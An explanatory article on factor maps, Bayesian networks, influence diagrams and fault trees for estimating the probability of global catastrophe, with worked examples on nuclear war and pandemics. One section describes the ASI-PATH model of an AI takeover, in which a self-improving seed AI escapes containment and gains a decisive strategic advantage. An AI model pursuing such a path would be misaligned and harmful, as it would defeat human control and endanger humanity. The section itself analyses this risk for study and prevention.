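# Factor maps and influence diagrams for estimating the probability of catastrophe and other uncertain long-run quantities

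## What is a factor map, and how does it differ from other diagrams of risk?

A factor map is a layered diagram of the factors that an analyst thinks influence one uncertain quantity. This target quantity, such as the probability that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity before 2100, is at the top. The events and conditions that directly affect it are in the layer below, and the factors that affect those are lower still, with arrows pointing up the page. Some factor maps include numbers that let readers compute the target quantity, while others are only drawings. People who study global catastrophe use both kinds. The numerical kind derives from tools that engineers and decision analysts built for more ordinary problems, such as whether a machine will fail or whether to drill for oil.

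### Estimates without a track record

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can estimate the probability of the end of civilisation this way. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about how likely humanity is to suffer extinction, collapse or a comparable disaster. They found that 45% of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

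Estimates of a risk can differ widely even when researchers have data and a model. Beard and colleagues describe two teams' estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a global pandemic. Both teams used the same simple model, in which a worker catches the virus and the laboratory's safeguards then fail to contain it, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

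Those two teams showed their working, so a reader can look for the step where they disagree, which isn't possible with a bare number. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-range questions) and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophes. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* gives the results for human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts, about eight times as high. Those two figures don't show whether the groups disagreed about how capable AI would become, whether people would keep control of it, or whether anyone would survive if they did not. Individual estimates differ far more. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, a 2026 post from a project at AI Safety Camp, lists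 the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate for extinction as below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's as above 99.99%.

A usable target quantity also needs a defined event and a deadline. Globaia mentions a figure of 10% from a survey of AI researchers but points out that the survey set no date, so nobody can convert the figure to a yearly risk or compare it with the tournament's figures.

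### Degrees of belief

Frequentists tie a probability to how often an event occurs in repeated trials, but there are no repeated trials of a one-off catastrophe that has never happened. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so someone who gives a catastrophe a 3% chance is about as confident of it as of drawing a marked ball from an urn with 3 marked balls and 97 plain ones. Beard and colleagues observe that the Bayesian view dominates the study of existential risk, though frequentist methods are more common in public health.

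Beliefs of this kind are personal, but they still have to fit together. Most of the fitting is done with conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

From this follows the law of total probability. If B either happens or does not, then

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of a major war before 2100. The analyst puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 20% if the war comes and at 1% if it does not. Then

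P(catastrophe) = 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.020 + 0.009 = 0.029

or 2.9%. (These numbers, like the others below that come without a source, are made up for illustration.) A critic who finds 2.9% too high now has three inputs to quarrel with, and can see that about two thirds of the total comes through war.

The breakdown can also show disagreement between people whose totals match, which a survey of totals alone would not show. A second analyst might give war only a 2% chance but think that catastrophe would follow it 95% of the time, and keep the 1% chance of catastrophe for a world at peace. The total is 0.019 + 0.0098, which again rounds to 2.9%. The first analyst thinks humanity would probably get through a major war and the second thinks it almost certainly would not, so they ought to disagree about whether to spend money on food stockpiles.

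*AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about published estimates of the risk from AI. Forecasters who don't give explicit estimates for the propositions a conclusion depends on may introduce errors into the calculation, and they make it harder for others to find the point of disagreement.

### Nodes, links and parents

The war example is a very small factor map, with two nodes and one link. A node is one factor, event or condition in the diagram, and a link is an arrow from one node to another. A link means that the first node affects the second or is informative about it, and the difference between these two meanings is important. A node's parents are the nodes with links pointing directly to it, so war is the parent of catastrophe.

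If no path along the arrows ever leads back to its starting node, the network is a directed acyclic graph. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph in which every node has a probability for each combination of its parents' states. (Analysts keep these numbers in conditional probability tables, one for each node.)

A slightly larger case shows what this buys. Take four yes-or-no nodes: a crisis between great powers, a nuclear war, a halt in the world's food trade, and a global catastrophe. Draw links from the crisis to the war and to the trade halt, and from each of those to the catastrophe. Four yes-or-no events can combine in 16 ways, and the joint probability is the list of the probabilities of all 16. Since they must add up to one, an analyst without a diagram has 15 numbers to supply. With the diagram, the joint probability breaks into factors:

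P(crisis, war, halt, catastrophe) = P(crisis) × P(war | crisis) × P(halt | crisis) × P(catastrophe | war, halt)

The analyst needs nine probabilities: one for the crisis, two each for war and the trade halt (one with the crisis and one without it), and four for catastrophe, one for each combination of its two parents' states. To get the target quantity, the analyst adds up the probabilities of the eight combinations in which the catastrophe happens, which is the law of total probability again with more terms. In a diagram of any size, the joint probability of the nodes is the product of each node's probability given its parents. The diagram reduces the count by much more as nodes are added. Ten yes-or-no nodes need 1,023 probabilities without a diagram, and at most 80 with one if no node has more than three parents.

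A factor map needs fewer numbers because some links are missing, and each missing link is a claim about the world. According to *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013), once the states of a node's parents are fixed, the node is independent of everything else in the graph except its descendants. The example has no link between the war and the trade halt, so the analyst has made the absurd claim that, for someone who already knows whether there was a crisis, news of a nuclear war would carry no information about whether grain ships still sail. The analyst can fix this by drawing the link and supplying two more numbers, for a total of eleven. People reviewing a factor map tend to argue about the arrows that are drawn, but the missing ones deserve at least as much suspicion.

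Because the graph can't contain cycles, an analyst can order the nodes with parents before children and multiply the conditional probabilities in that order. But real crises often involve feedback loops, which such a graph can't represent directly.

### The influence diagram

A Bayesian network represents what someone believes. An influence diagram also represents what someone can do and what they want. It is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes, which gives three types of node:

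- Chance nodes stand for uncertain events, as in any Bayesian network. Analysts usually draw them as circles or ovals.
- Decision nodes stand for choices and appear as squares or rectangles.
- The value node stands for what the decision maker is trying to get, such as profit or lives saved. Its shape varies: a diamond in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013), a rounded rectangle in other works.

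The meaning of an arrow, or arc, depends on the kind of node it points to. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 2019) distinguishes conditioning arcs, which point into chance nodes and mark probabilistic dependence, from informational arcs, which point into decision nodes. An informational arc from a radar warning to the decision whether to launch missiles means that the leader will have seen the warning before deciding, not that the warning makes either choice more likely.

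*DAVID* (Shachter, 2013), which describes a Macintosh program from the 1980s, uses the standard example of an oil prospector who decides whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. The amount of oil and the structure of the rock are chance nodes, and profit is the value node. The program solves the diagram by removing nodes one at a time. It averages over the chance nodes and picks the option with the best expected result at each decision node, until only the best policy and its value remain. An analyst can also add an arrow from the amount of oil to the drilling decision, as if the prospector knew the amount before deciding. The difference in expected profit between the two diagrams is the value of that knowledge.

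Influence diagrams emerged in the 1970s from decision analysis, the practice of setting out a hard choice in terms of options, probabilities and preferences. Ronald Howard, James Matheson and their colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute wanted a computer to do some of the work of modelling decisions with many uncertain variables. Until then, analysts had mostly drawn decision trees, where every option and outcome gets its own branch. A tree with ten yes-or-no uncertainties in a row has 1,024 tips, while an influence diagram shows them as ten ovals.

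Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, their founding paper, *Influence Diagrams*, circulated as a 1981 technical report, and readers had to hunt for copies until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005. Its abstract describes the diagrams as formal enough for computers and yet "easily understood by people in all walks of life". Horvitz thinks this ease of understanding mattered more in practice than the formality, because it let people with no technical training take part in the analysis. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, argues that the original version had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning because it lacked a formal account of independence and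 inference. He says that Bayesian networks, which researchers defined by those features, became the centre of attention instead.

Howard later came to prefer the name "relevance diagram" for an influence diagram that contains only uncertainties. *Influence Diagrams*, an appendix to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, explains that he did so because an arrow means that knowledge of one event is relevant to knowledge of another, not that the first event influences the second.

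### One arrow, three readings

Howard's caution matters when somebody has to act on a map. Suppose an arrow runs from "nuclear forces stay on high alert" to "nuclear war". If the probability of high alert is 20%, and the probability of war is 30% given high alert and 5% without it, then the total probability of war is 0.06 + 0.04, or 10%, as in the earlier example.

The arrow can mean "causes". High alert leaves leaders only minutes to judge a warning, so a false alarm is more likely to end in a launch. If nothing else links alert status to war, a treaty that takes all forces off alert cuts the probability of war from 10% to 5%.

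It could also be read as "is evidence for". In that case, hostility between governments leads them to keep their forces on alert and also leads to war. For simplicity, suppose that forces are on alert exactly when governments are hostile, and that the alert itself has no effect. The numbers are still 20%, 30%, 5%, and 10% for war. But the treaty now leaves the probability of war at 10%, because the governments are as hostile after it as before.

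The difference is crucial to someone choosing a policy, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how likely war is. Neither reader can tell from the drawing or the probabilities which case applies.

An arrow can also be read a third way, as "is a reason to believe". Suppose one debater says that war is likely because forces are on high alert, and another adds that a retired general has publicly reported the alert. In a diagram of the debate, both remarks have arrows to the conclusion. But someone who already knows about the alert learns nothing more about war from the general's report, so an analyst who turned each arrow into a number and added up the effects would count one fact twice.

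Under the evidential reading, the arrow can point either way. With the figures above, the probability of high alert is 60% given war and about 16% given no war, so an analyst could draw the arrow from war to alert, attach those two numbers, and describe the same beliefs. *Theory-Based Inductive Learning* (2013) gives the general rule, taken from Howard and Matheson, that an analyst can use Bayes' theorem to reverse an arrow between chance nodes without adding any false claim of independence, so long as all the probabilities rest on the same information. Shachter's oil diagram has an arrow from the amount of oil to the seismic structure, with a 60% chance of finding no structure if the site is dry and a 10% chance if it is soaking. Oil does not fold rock (if anything, folded rock traps oil), but the arrow is still valid because it represents information.

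Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, calls it "a potentially dangerous move" to read an arrow in a directed acyclic graph as direct causal dependence, since nothing in the mathematics of the graph justifies it. Dawid compares four graphs on three nodes. Three of them, the chain A → B → C, the same chain reversed, and the fork A ← B → C, all represent the claim that for someone who knows B, A carries no information about C. Because these three causal structures imply the same independences, nobody could use independences to tell them apart, however much observational data they had. In the fourth graph, A → B ← C, A and C are unrelated until someone learns about B. For example, an asteroid strike and a nuclear war are unrelated until someone hears that harvests have failed worldwide, and then evidence against one makes the other more likely.

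*Causality* (2018) shows by contradiction that an arrow in a graph does not necessarily represent causation. It gives two graphs that represent the same probabilities. In one, a directed path leads from education through a third variable to earnings, and in the other, no directed path joins education to earnings. If arrows always represented causation, education would both affect earnings and not affect them.

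Causal graphs need extra assumptions. *Can large language models build causal graphs?* (2023) lists two, that each arrow stands for a direct causal effect and that the graph includes every common cause of any pair of its variables. The alert map fails the second condition if hostility drives both alert and war but is missing from the map. A map of a global catastrophe will hardly ever meet that condition in full, because politics and economics affect so many things at once. So it is safer to read the arrows as evidential by default, and to ask for a separate argument wherever someone proposes to lower a risk by acting on a node.

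### Other diagrams of risk

Risk analysts draw many other box-and-arrow diagrams, and they look alike at a glance. They differ in what an arrow means and in whether the diagram yields a probability.

| Diagram | What an arrow or line means | Does it yield a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | The parent is informative about the child, and may or may not cause it | Yes, for any node |
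| Influence diagram | The same between chance nodes; "known at the time" when it enters a decision | Yes, and a best decision too |
| Fault tree | The lower event helps to bring about the upper one through an AND or OR gate | Yes, simply if the basic events are independent |
| Event tree | This outcome may come next, after everything earlier on the branch | Yes, for each path |
| Causal loop diagram | A change in one quantity pushes another up or down | No, not without equations for the rates of change |
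| Causal map | Somebody believes that one thing influences another | No |
| Argument or crux map | One claim is a reason for or against another | No, not until someone turns the claims into events with probabilities |

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to its causes. In NASA's 2002 *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, the analyst specifies an undesired state of a system and then looks for "all realistic ways" it can occur. Suppose that war can start by accident or on purpose. An accidental war needs both a false alarm (10%) and a leader who believes it (5%), so an AND gate joins them and their probabilities multiply to 0.5%. A deliberate attack has a 2% chance. Either route leads to war, so an OR gate joins the two, and the probability of war is one minus the chance that neither happens, or 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 ≈ 2.5%.

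This arithmetic holds only if the basic events are independent. In *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams*, Shachter and Bertrand (1987) considered the classic fault tree too restrictive for most problems because it requires this independence. In a tense year, for example, leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm and a deliberate attack is also more likely, but the classic tree cannot represent tension as a shared cause. Shachter and Bertrand kept the gates and let the uncertain events underneath depend on one another, which makes the diagram a special kind of influence diagram.

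Beard and colleagues compare fault trees and Bayesian networks as tools for work on existential risk. They cite a proof that every fault tree has a corresponding Bayesian network, and they rate Bayesian networks high and fault trees low for handling uncertainty. But Bayesian networks take effort to build, since someone must supply a probability for every conditional relationship, and when evidence is thin the answer can depend heavily on the modeller's prior beliefs. Researchers had already drawn fault trees for nuclear war and for AI safety, but Beard and colleagues knew of no Bayesian network that anyone had applied directly to existential risk.

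In an event tree, the analyst works in the other direction, starting with a triggering event and working forward through what could follow. The probability of a path is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. Beard and colleagues describe an estimate of this kind by Martin Hellman, who multiplied the probabilities of four events in sequence to get the probability of a nuclear war growing out of something like the Cuban missile crisis.

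Herrington's map of the debate over AI is closely related, but its lines represent divisions between cases rather than time or influence. The user picks a danger and a time frame. The tree then splits all possible worlds into those where AI makes the danger more likely and those where it does not, splits the first group by whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several, and continues for two more levels. The law of total probability combines the branches into an overall probability. Because each split is purely logical, people who disagree about everything else can fill in the same tree, which was the purpose of the design. Some commenters on the post felt that this left out what they cared about. One wanted the tree to include how fast AI would advance and whether present alignment techniques would keep working, and another wanted it to include the chance of a treaty banning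 the most capable systems. The first commenter conceded that a tree with too many questions gets unwieldy. Adding a treaty to a tree requires another split on every branch where it matters, whereas a Bayesian network would need only one more node with a few links.

The diagrams in the last three rows of the table are mostly for thinking and talking. A causal loop diagram of famine and unrest might have arrows from failed harvests to unrest, from unrest to abandoned farms, and from abandoned farms back to failed harvests. Bayesian networks don't allow such loops. A causal map records people's beliefs about what influences what. Researchers in management, ecology and other fields have drawn causal maps since the 1970s, often from interviews. They can count how many interviewees drew a given link, but if 12 out of 20 believe in an influence, that doesn't mean its strength is 60%. In an argument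 map, the boxes hold claims. People who make one to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the target quantity, keep only the claims that people disagree about. To turn an argument map into a Bayesian network, someone has to restate each claim as something that will turn out true or false, decide which reasons repeat each other, and replace "supports" with conditional probabilities.

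### The name

"Factor map" is a fairly recent name for this family of diagrams, and it has no standard definition or associated body of theorems. The older literature uses many other names for the versions with numbers, including belief network, relevance diagram and, in Heckerman's work, knowledge map. A diagram called a factor map may be a full Bayesian network or a causal map with a few percentages written beside the arrows.

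The factors in a factor map are events and conditions that an analyst has chosen and named, usually because there is hardly any data. The name is unrelated to factor analysis, a statistical technique that extracts factors from data. It explains correlations among many measured variables, such as school test scores, by a few unmeasured ones, such as general ability. As *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* notes, a factor analysis model is itself a directed acyclic graph, and this similarity to factor maps may add to the confusion.

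## How is the probability of a catastrophe broken into layers?

An analyst builds a factor map from the top down, starting by defining the target quantity, including what event counts, how severe it must be, and by when it must happen. The definition is good enough if two people who disagree about everything else would agree afterwards on whether the event happened. The term "global catastrophe" does not meet this standard on its own. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on extinction risk, observes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

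### Fixing the target

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave separate probabilities for two thresholds, catastrophe and extinction. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The choice of threshold made a big difference to the estimates. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

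The tournament's definition also requires the deaths to occur within five years. If a hotter climate killed a tenth of humanity over fifty years, it would not meet that definition, even though it would be among the worst things ever to happen.

Even extinction, which seems the easiest event to define, needs a deadline, because without one its probability is 100%. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simple definition of an existential catastrophe as human extinction, partly because humanity is bound to go extinct sooner or later.

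The hard part of defining nuclear war is deciding what to exclude. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines it as an attack by one state on another with nuclear weapons. This excludes terrorist bombs and accidental explosions, unless they set off a war between states. The definition has no minimum level of damage, so the Second World War counts. Someone worried about the end of civilisation needs a higher threshold, and could choose from the three levels of conflict that Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) distinguishes: a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, a limited nuclear war, and an all-out one.

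Some targets cannot be checked by any date. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three outcomes as existential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They point out that a society that has not recovered by a chosen year might still recover later. An analyst who wants a checkable target could instead ask for the probability of a collapse from which humanity has not recovered by 2200.

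### Converting between periods

Published estimates cover different periods, so an analyst often has to convert them before comparing them or putting them in the same map. The usual method assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the event is equally likely to strike in any year if it hasn't struck already. If λ is the average number of events per year, the probability of at least one event in t years is

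P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Suppose the risk is 10% per century. Then exp(−100λ) = 0.90, so λ is about 0.00105 per year. The risk in a single year is about 0.105%, and the risk over 30 years is 1 − exp(−0.0316), or 3.1%. Simple division gives 0.1% and 3%, which is close enough for most purposes.

Multiplying an event's annual rate by the number of years overstates its probability when the risk is high. In an illustration by Baum and colleagues, an event with a rate of 0.1 per year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a decade, not 100%, because some decades will have two or more events and others none.

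A constant hazard is often a bad assumption. It is reasonable for asteroids, which arrive at about the same rate whatever people do, but not for a technology that doesn't exist yet or is changing quickly. The tournament's superforecasters gave a catastrophe from AI a 0.01% chance by 2030 and a 2.13% chance by 2100. At a constant hazard, 2.13% over the 78 years from 2022 implies about 0.22% over the first eight, which is around twenty times their forecast. They evidently expected the yearly risk to rise, so a constant rate calculated from their 2100 figure would overstate the risk they saw before 2030 and understate the risk they saw afterwards.

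Converting a yearly risk into a risk per century can give the wrong answer even if the yearly risk is constant, when its value is uncertain. An analyst might think the yearly risk is either zero or 4%, with an even chance of each. The average is 2% a year, which converts to 87% per century. But if the yearly risk is zero, so is the risk per century, and if it is 4%, the risk per century is 98%. The analyst's probability for the century is therefore 49%. Converting each possible yearly risk separately and then averaging the results avoids this error.

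### Three ways to split a node

Once the target is fixed, the analyst can split it in three ways, and each has its own arithmetic.

An analyst can divide the future into **exclusive cases** and use the law of total probability to add up the probability of catastrophe across them. There can be any number of cases, such as slow, moderate and fast vaccine development, but they must not overlap and must cover everything that could happen. Every split in Herrington's tree of the AI debate is of this kind.

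An analyst can also list **alternative causes**, any of which would be enough to produce the event, and join them with an OR gate. A new pandemic might start naturally (8%), through a laboratory accident (4%) or through a deliberate release (2%). Adding these gives 14%, but that double-counts futures in which two of them happen. If the causes are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.98, or 13.4%. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 8%, when the rarer causes occur only alongside the most common one, to 14%, when no two occur together. Any cause missing from the list makes the total too low.

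The third option is to list **steps that must all occur** and multiply them, as at an AND gate:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If a pathogen has a 4% chance of escaping from a laboratory, a 25% chance of spreading worldwide once it escapes, and a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity once it spreads worldwide, then multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance that all three happen. The multiplication is valid whether or not the steps are independent, as long as the analyst estimates each one assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. People find it hard to make estimates this way. A pathogen that has already got past a laboratory's safeguards and every national quarantine is probably unusually dangerous, so the 5% has to be an estimate for that pathogen, not for a typical one.

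Every step must also be necessary. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument about power-seeking AI is a well-known chain of this type. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access into one general score for AI risk, because a zero for any factor would make the whole score zero. An AI with no autonomy can still help a person who wants to do harm. Autonomy is necessary on one route to catastrophe but not on another, so the routes need separate branches under an OR gate.

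### A map of catastrophe from superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines a fault tree with an influence diagram. Barrett and Baum, who both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), called the model ASI-PATH. It concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the scenario they model, a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware goes through a "takeoff", in which each version builds a more intelligent one. The resulting AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.

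The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by such a system. Barrett and Baum leave open what counts as one, but they assume in their model that humanity's loss of control is not a catastrophe in itself. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a permanent loss of influence would count. Two people with the same expectations about AI could therefore give very different probabilities of catastrophe if they used different definitions.

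Directly below the top event are two conditions joined by an AND gate: a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each of these divides into three more conditions. For a superintelligence to gain the advantage,

- superintelligence through takeoff must be possible,
- people must build a seed AI, and
- containment must fail, where containment means any measure that keeps the AI from gaining the advantage.

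For its actions to be unsafe,

- human attempts to make its goals safe must fail,
- the AI must not make its own goals safe, and
- nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe goals.

All six conditions are necessary, so the catastrophe doesn't happen if any one of them is false. This is a strong claim about the last three in particular, because it means that a superintelligence with thoroughly unsafe goals would do no catastrophic harm if somebody could deter it. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that nobody could deter a system with a decisive advantage. Someone who agrees can set that condition's probability to 100% without changing the structure.

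The next layers use both OR and AND gates. A seed AI might be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else, and any one of these is enough. Brain emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model, and all three steps must succeed. Catch-all boxes appear throughout the map, covering other seed AIs, other new designs, and other ways for safety efforts to fail. These boxes make each list formally complete, but someone still has to estimate the probability of causes that nobody has thought of.

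AND and OR gates are easy to confuse when described in words. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails. Their next sentence, meant as a restatement, says that containment fails only if the AI takes off *and* nobody contains the result. The second version fits their definition of containment, because an AI that never takes off gains no decisive advantage. If each barrier independently has a 50% chance of failing, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

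Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum deliberately left a gate undecided. They list four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI before takeoff: safe final goals, goals that stay stable, openness to further training, and any other measures. Nobody knew whether one of these would be enough or all four would be needed, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure independently has a 30% chance of failing. If any one is enough, the safeguards fail only when all four measures fail, which has a probability of 0.8%. If all four are needed, the safeguards fail when any measure fails, which has a probability of 76%. Changing the 30% to 20% or 40% would matter less than the choice of gate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning probabilities to the possible gates and calculating the result for each.

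The decision nodes attach near the bottom of the map. They represent five interventions: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from "review boards" to each type of seed AI, instead of one arrow to "seed AI is created", because the effect may differ by type. A board might catch a large project to imitate parts of the brain but miss an intelligence that emerges from existing computer networks. Enhanced humans might keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one, so those arrows go only to the slow types. Separate arrows mean many more effects to estimate. In one part of the map, three approaches to making goals safe, five ways for each to fail, and two periods for the failure produce 30 bottom nodes, and "encourage safety" could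 have a different effect on each.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the parameters were highly uncertain. They thought rigorous estimates would take much more research, and they expected the map's structure to change as the field matured. This fits GCRI's general policy, described in its *Risk & Decision Analysis*, of putting numbers on even very uncertain quantities, but only where it sees a sufficiently rigorous basis. Still, Barrett and Baum called quantification an important next task. Without probabilities, readers can use the map to see where an intervention would act, but not to judge whether it is worth paying for.

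### Fault trees for nuclear war

Research on nuclear war has more history to draw on. Since 1945 there have been many false alarms and crises but no nuclear war, so analysts split the path to war into early steps that have happened and later ones that have not.

Martin Hellman's chain of four events is the simplest case. As Baum and colleagues report it, Hellman took two numbers from the historical record: 0.06 initiating events per year, and a one-in-three chance that such an event grows into a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The record contains no case of the last two steps, the first use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war, so Hellman gave each a range of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the four numbers gives a rate of full-scale nuclear war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. All of that 25-fold spread comes from the two steps without data. Baum and colleagues argue that Hellman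 should have used ranges for the first two steps as well, since he counted only three possible initiating events.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fuller tree for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. In such a war, one side mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The tree follows the American chain of command, and the model assumes that Russia's is roughly the same. A signal from one sensor system leads to a Missile Display Conference. If a second system appears to confirm it, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who has at most half an hour to decide whether to launch.

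At the top of the tree, an OR gate joins launches in calm periods to launches during a crisis. Below it, AND gates combine a false alarm, its promotion up the chain, and a decision to launch. The alarm can come from an ordinary cause, such as a faulty computer chip, or from a terrorist's nuclear bomb that looks like an attack by the other country. During a crisis, a first-level alarm that nobody resolves in time can also go straight to the leaders.

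Barrett and colleagues model false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. At an OR gate, the analyst adds the rates of different alarms without correcting for overlap, because the goal is to count events, not to find whether at least one occurs. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the rate by the probability of each further condition. For example, two serious alarms a year, a 2% chance of promotion and a 5% chance of launch would give 0.002 wars per year. The formula for periods then converts this rate into a probability.

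The model's real inputs are American records from 1977 to 1983, when each year had 43 to 255 first-level conferences and either zero or two second-level ones. In the preprint, the mean estimate for inadvertent war is 2% a year, the median is 0.9%, and the 90% range is 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe a warning in calm times, the mean falls to about 1%.

About half of the mean risk comes from crises, which are rare. The model's average inputs are a 2.7% yearly chance of a crisis and a crisis length of about three weeks, so the two countries spend less than 0.2% of the time in crisis. The hazard during a crisis must therefore be hundreds of times the hazard on an ordinary day. A constant yearly rate is a long-run average over these very different conditions and would be useless for estimating next week's risk.

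The tree has a node for the time available to resolve an alarm, so Barrett and colleagues could also test a policy that would lengthen that time. Missiles from a submarine near the coast arrive sooner than missiles from another continent. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's shores, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Putting both countries' forces on lowered alert half the time would reduce it only to 0.5%. These comparisons are probably more trustworthy than the totals. Barrett and colleagues give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values, since some inputs are likely too high and the tree leaves out many ways for the system to fail.

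The 2018 model trades this detail for breadth. Baum and colleagues wanted to cover every route to nuclear war between any states, and found 14. The first branch contains six, in which a state knows it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first anyway: the trigger is a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, and escalation is either intentional or not. In the other branch, a state wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of its routes begin with a real explosion, such as a terrorist bomb or an accident, and four with a false alarm. The total rate is

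λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(first strike | threat) + λ(false belief) × P(strike | false belief)

Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents and matched them to the routes. Some fit more than one route, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which could have led to a deliberate American strike and also produced a false alarm about a missile heading for Florida. They gave no probability of war because they thought the numbers would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war, and without a judgement on that, a list of near misses can't be used to estimate the rate of war.

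### When to stop splitting

An analyst could keep dividing nodes forever, but each division adds numbers that someone has to supply. A practical rule, suggested by the 2018 nuclear model, is to split a node when its parts have different probabilities or call for different policies. Baum and colleagues separate accidental explosions at home from those on foreign soil because explosions at home are more likely to happen, while those on foreign soil are more likely to look like an attack. They also separate human error from technical faults because training and morale affect human error, while purchasing decisions affect technical faults.

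Another reason to split an event is that data may exist for some of its parts. Records exist of officers calling a Threat Assessment Conference but not of a false alarm leading to war, so it makes sense to keep dividing until the parts include something that people have counted. If experts would have to guess at each part as blindly as at the whole, a further split only adds work and makes the estimate look more rigorous than it is. Barrett and Baum came close to this situation with the safety of an AI's goals, where they described their diagrams as exploratory because nobody agreed on what safety would require.

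Trying extreme values also helps. If a node could be anywhere from 10% to 50% but the total hardly changes across that range, there's little point in refining it. In Hellman's chain, by contrast, moving one of the unknown steps across the same range multiplies the answer by five, so that step is a natural candidate for another layer.

### Splits by stage

The trees above are specific to one danger. A split by stage applies to many, because any process that kills everyone has to start, grow and finish. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe a layer of defence at each stage. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover if it does. The probability that a given risk causes extinction within a set period is

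p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it happens, and e is the probability that it ends in extinction, given that it becomes global.

If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing how many times each layer's probability could be halved with the resources available, rather than percentage points. Cutting c by two points, from 20% to 18%, reduces p by 10%, while cutting e by two points, from 5% to 3%, reduces it by 40%. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and almost nothing could lower it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. They recommend spending on all three layers when all can be improved and the budget is large, because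 the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out.

This advice depends on the target quantity. If the target is the probability of a global catastrophe instead of extinction, the formula is just c × g, and spending on resilience doesn't reduce it. Two funders could agree on every probability and still split their budgets differently because one cares mostly about preventing billions of deaths and the other about preventing extinction.

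The stages also show that "nuclear war" is too broad a label. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare a war that begins with a false alarm and causes a fatal nuclear winter with one that grows out of a proxy conflict and leaves a shattered civilisation that a later disaster destroys. Better warning systems would help prevent the first war, and diplomacy would help prevent the second. Stored food would help people survive the winter, but wouldn't by itself restore the shattered civilisation's ability to deal with the later disaster.

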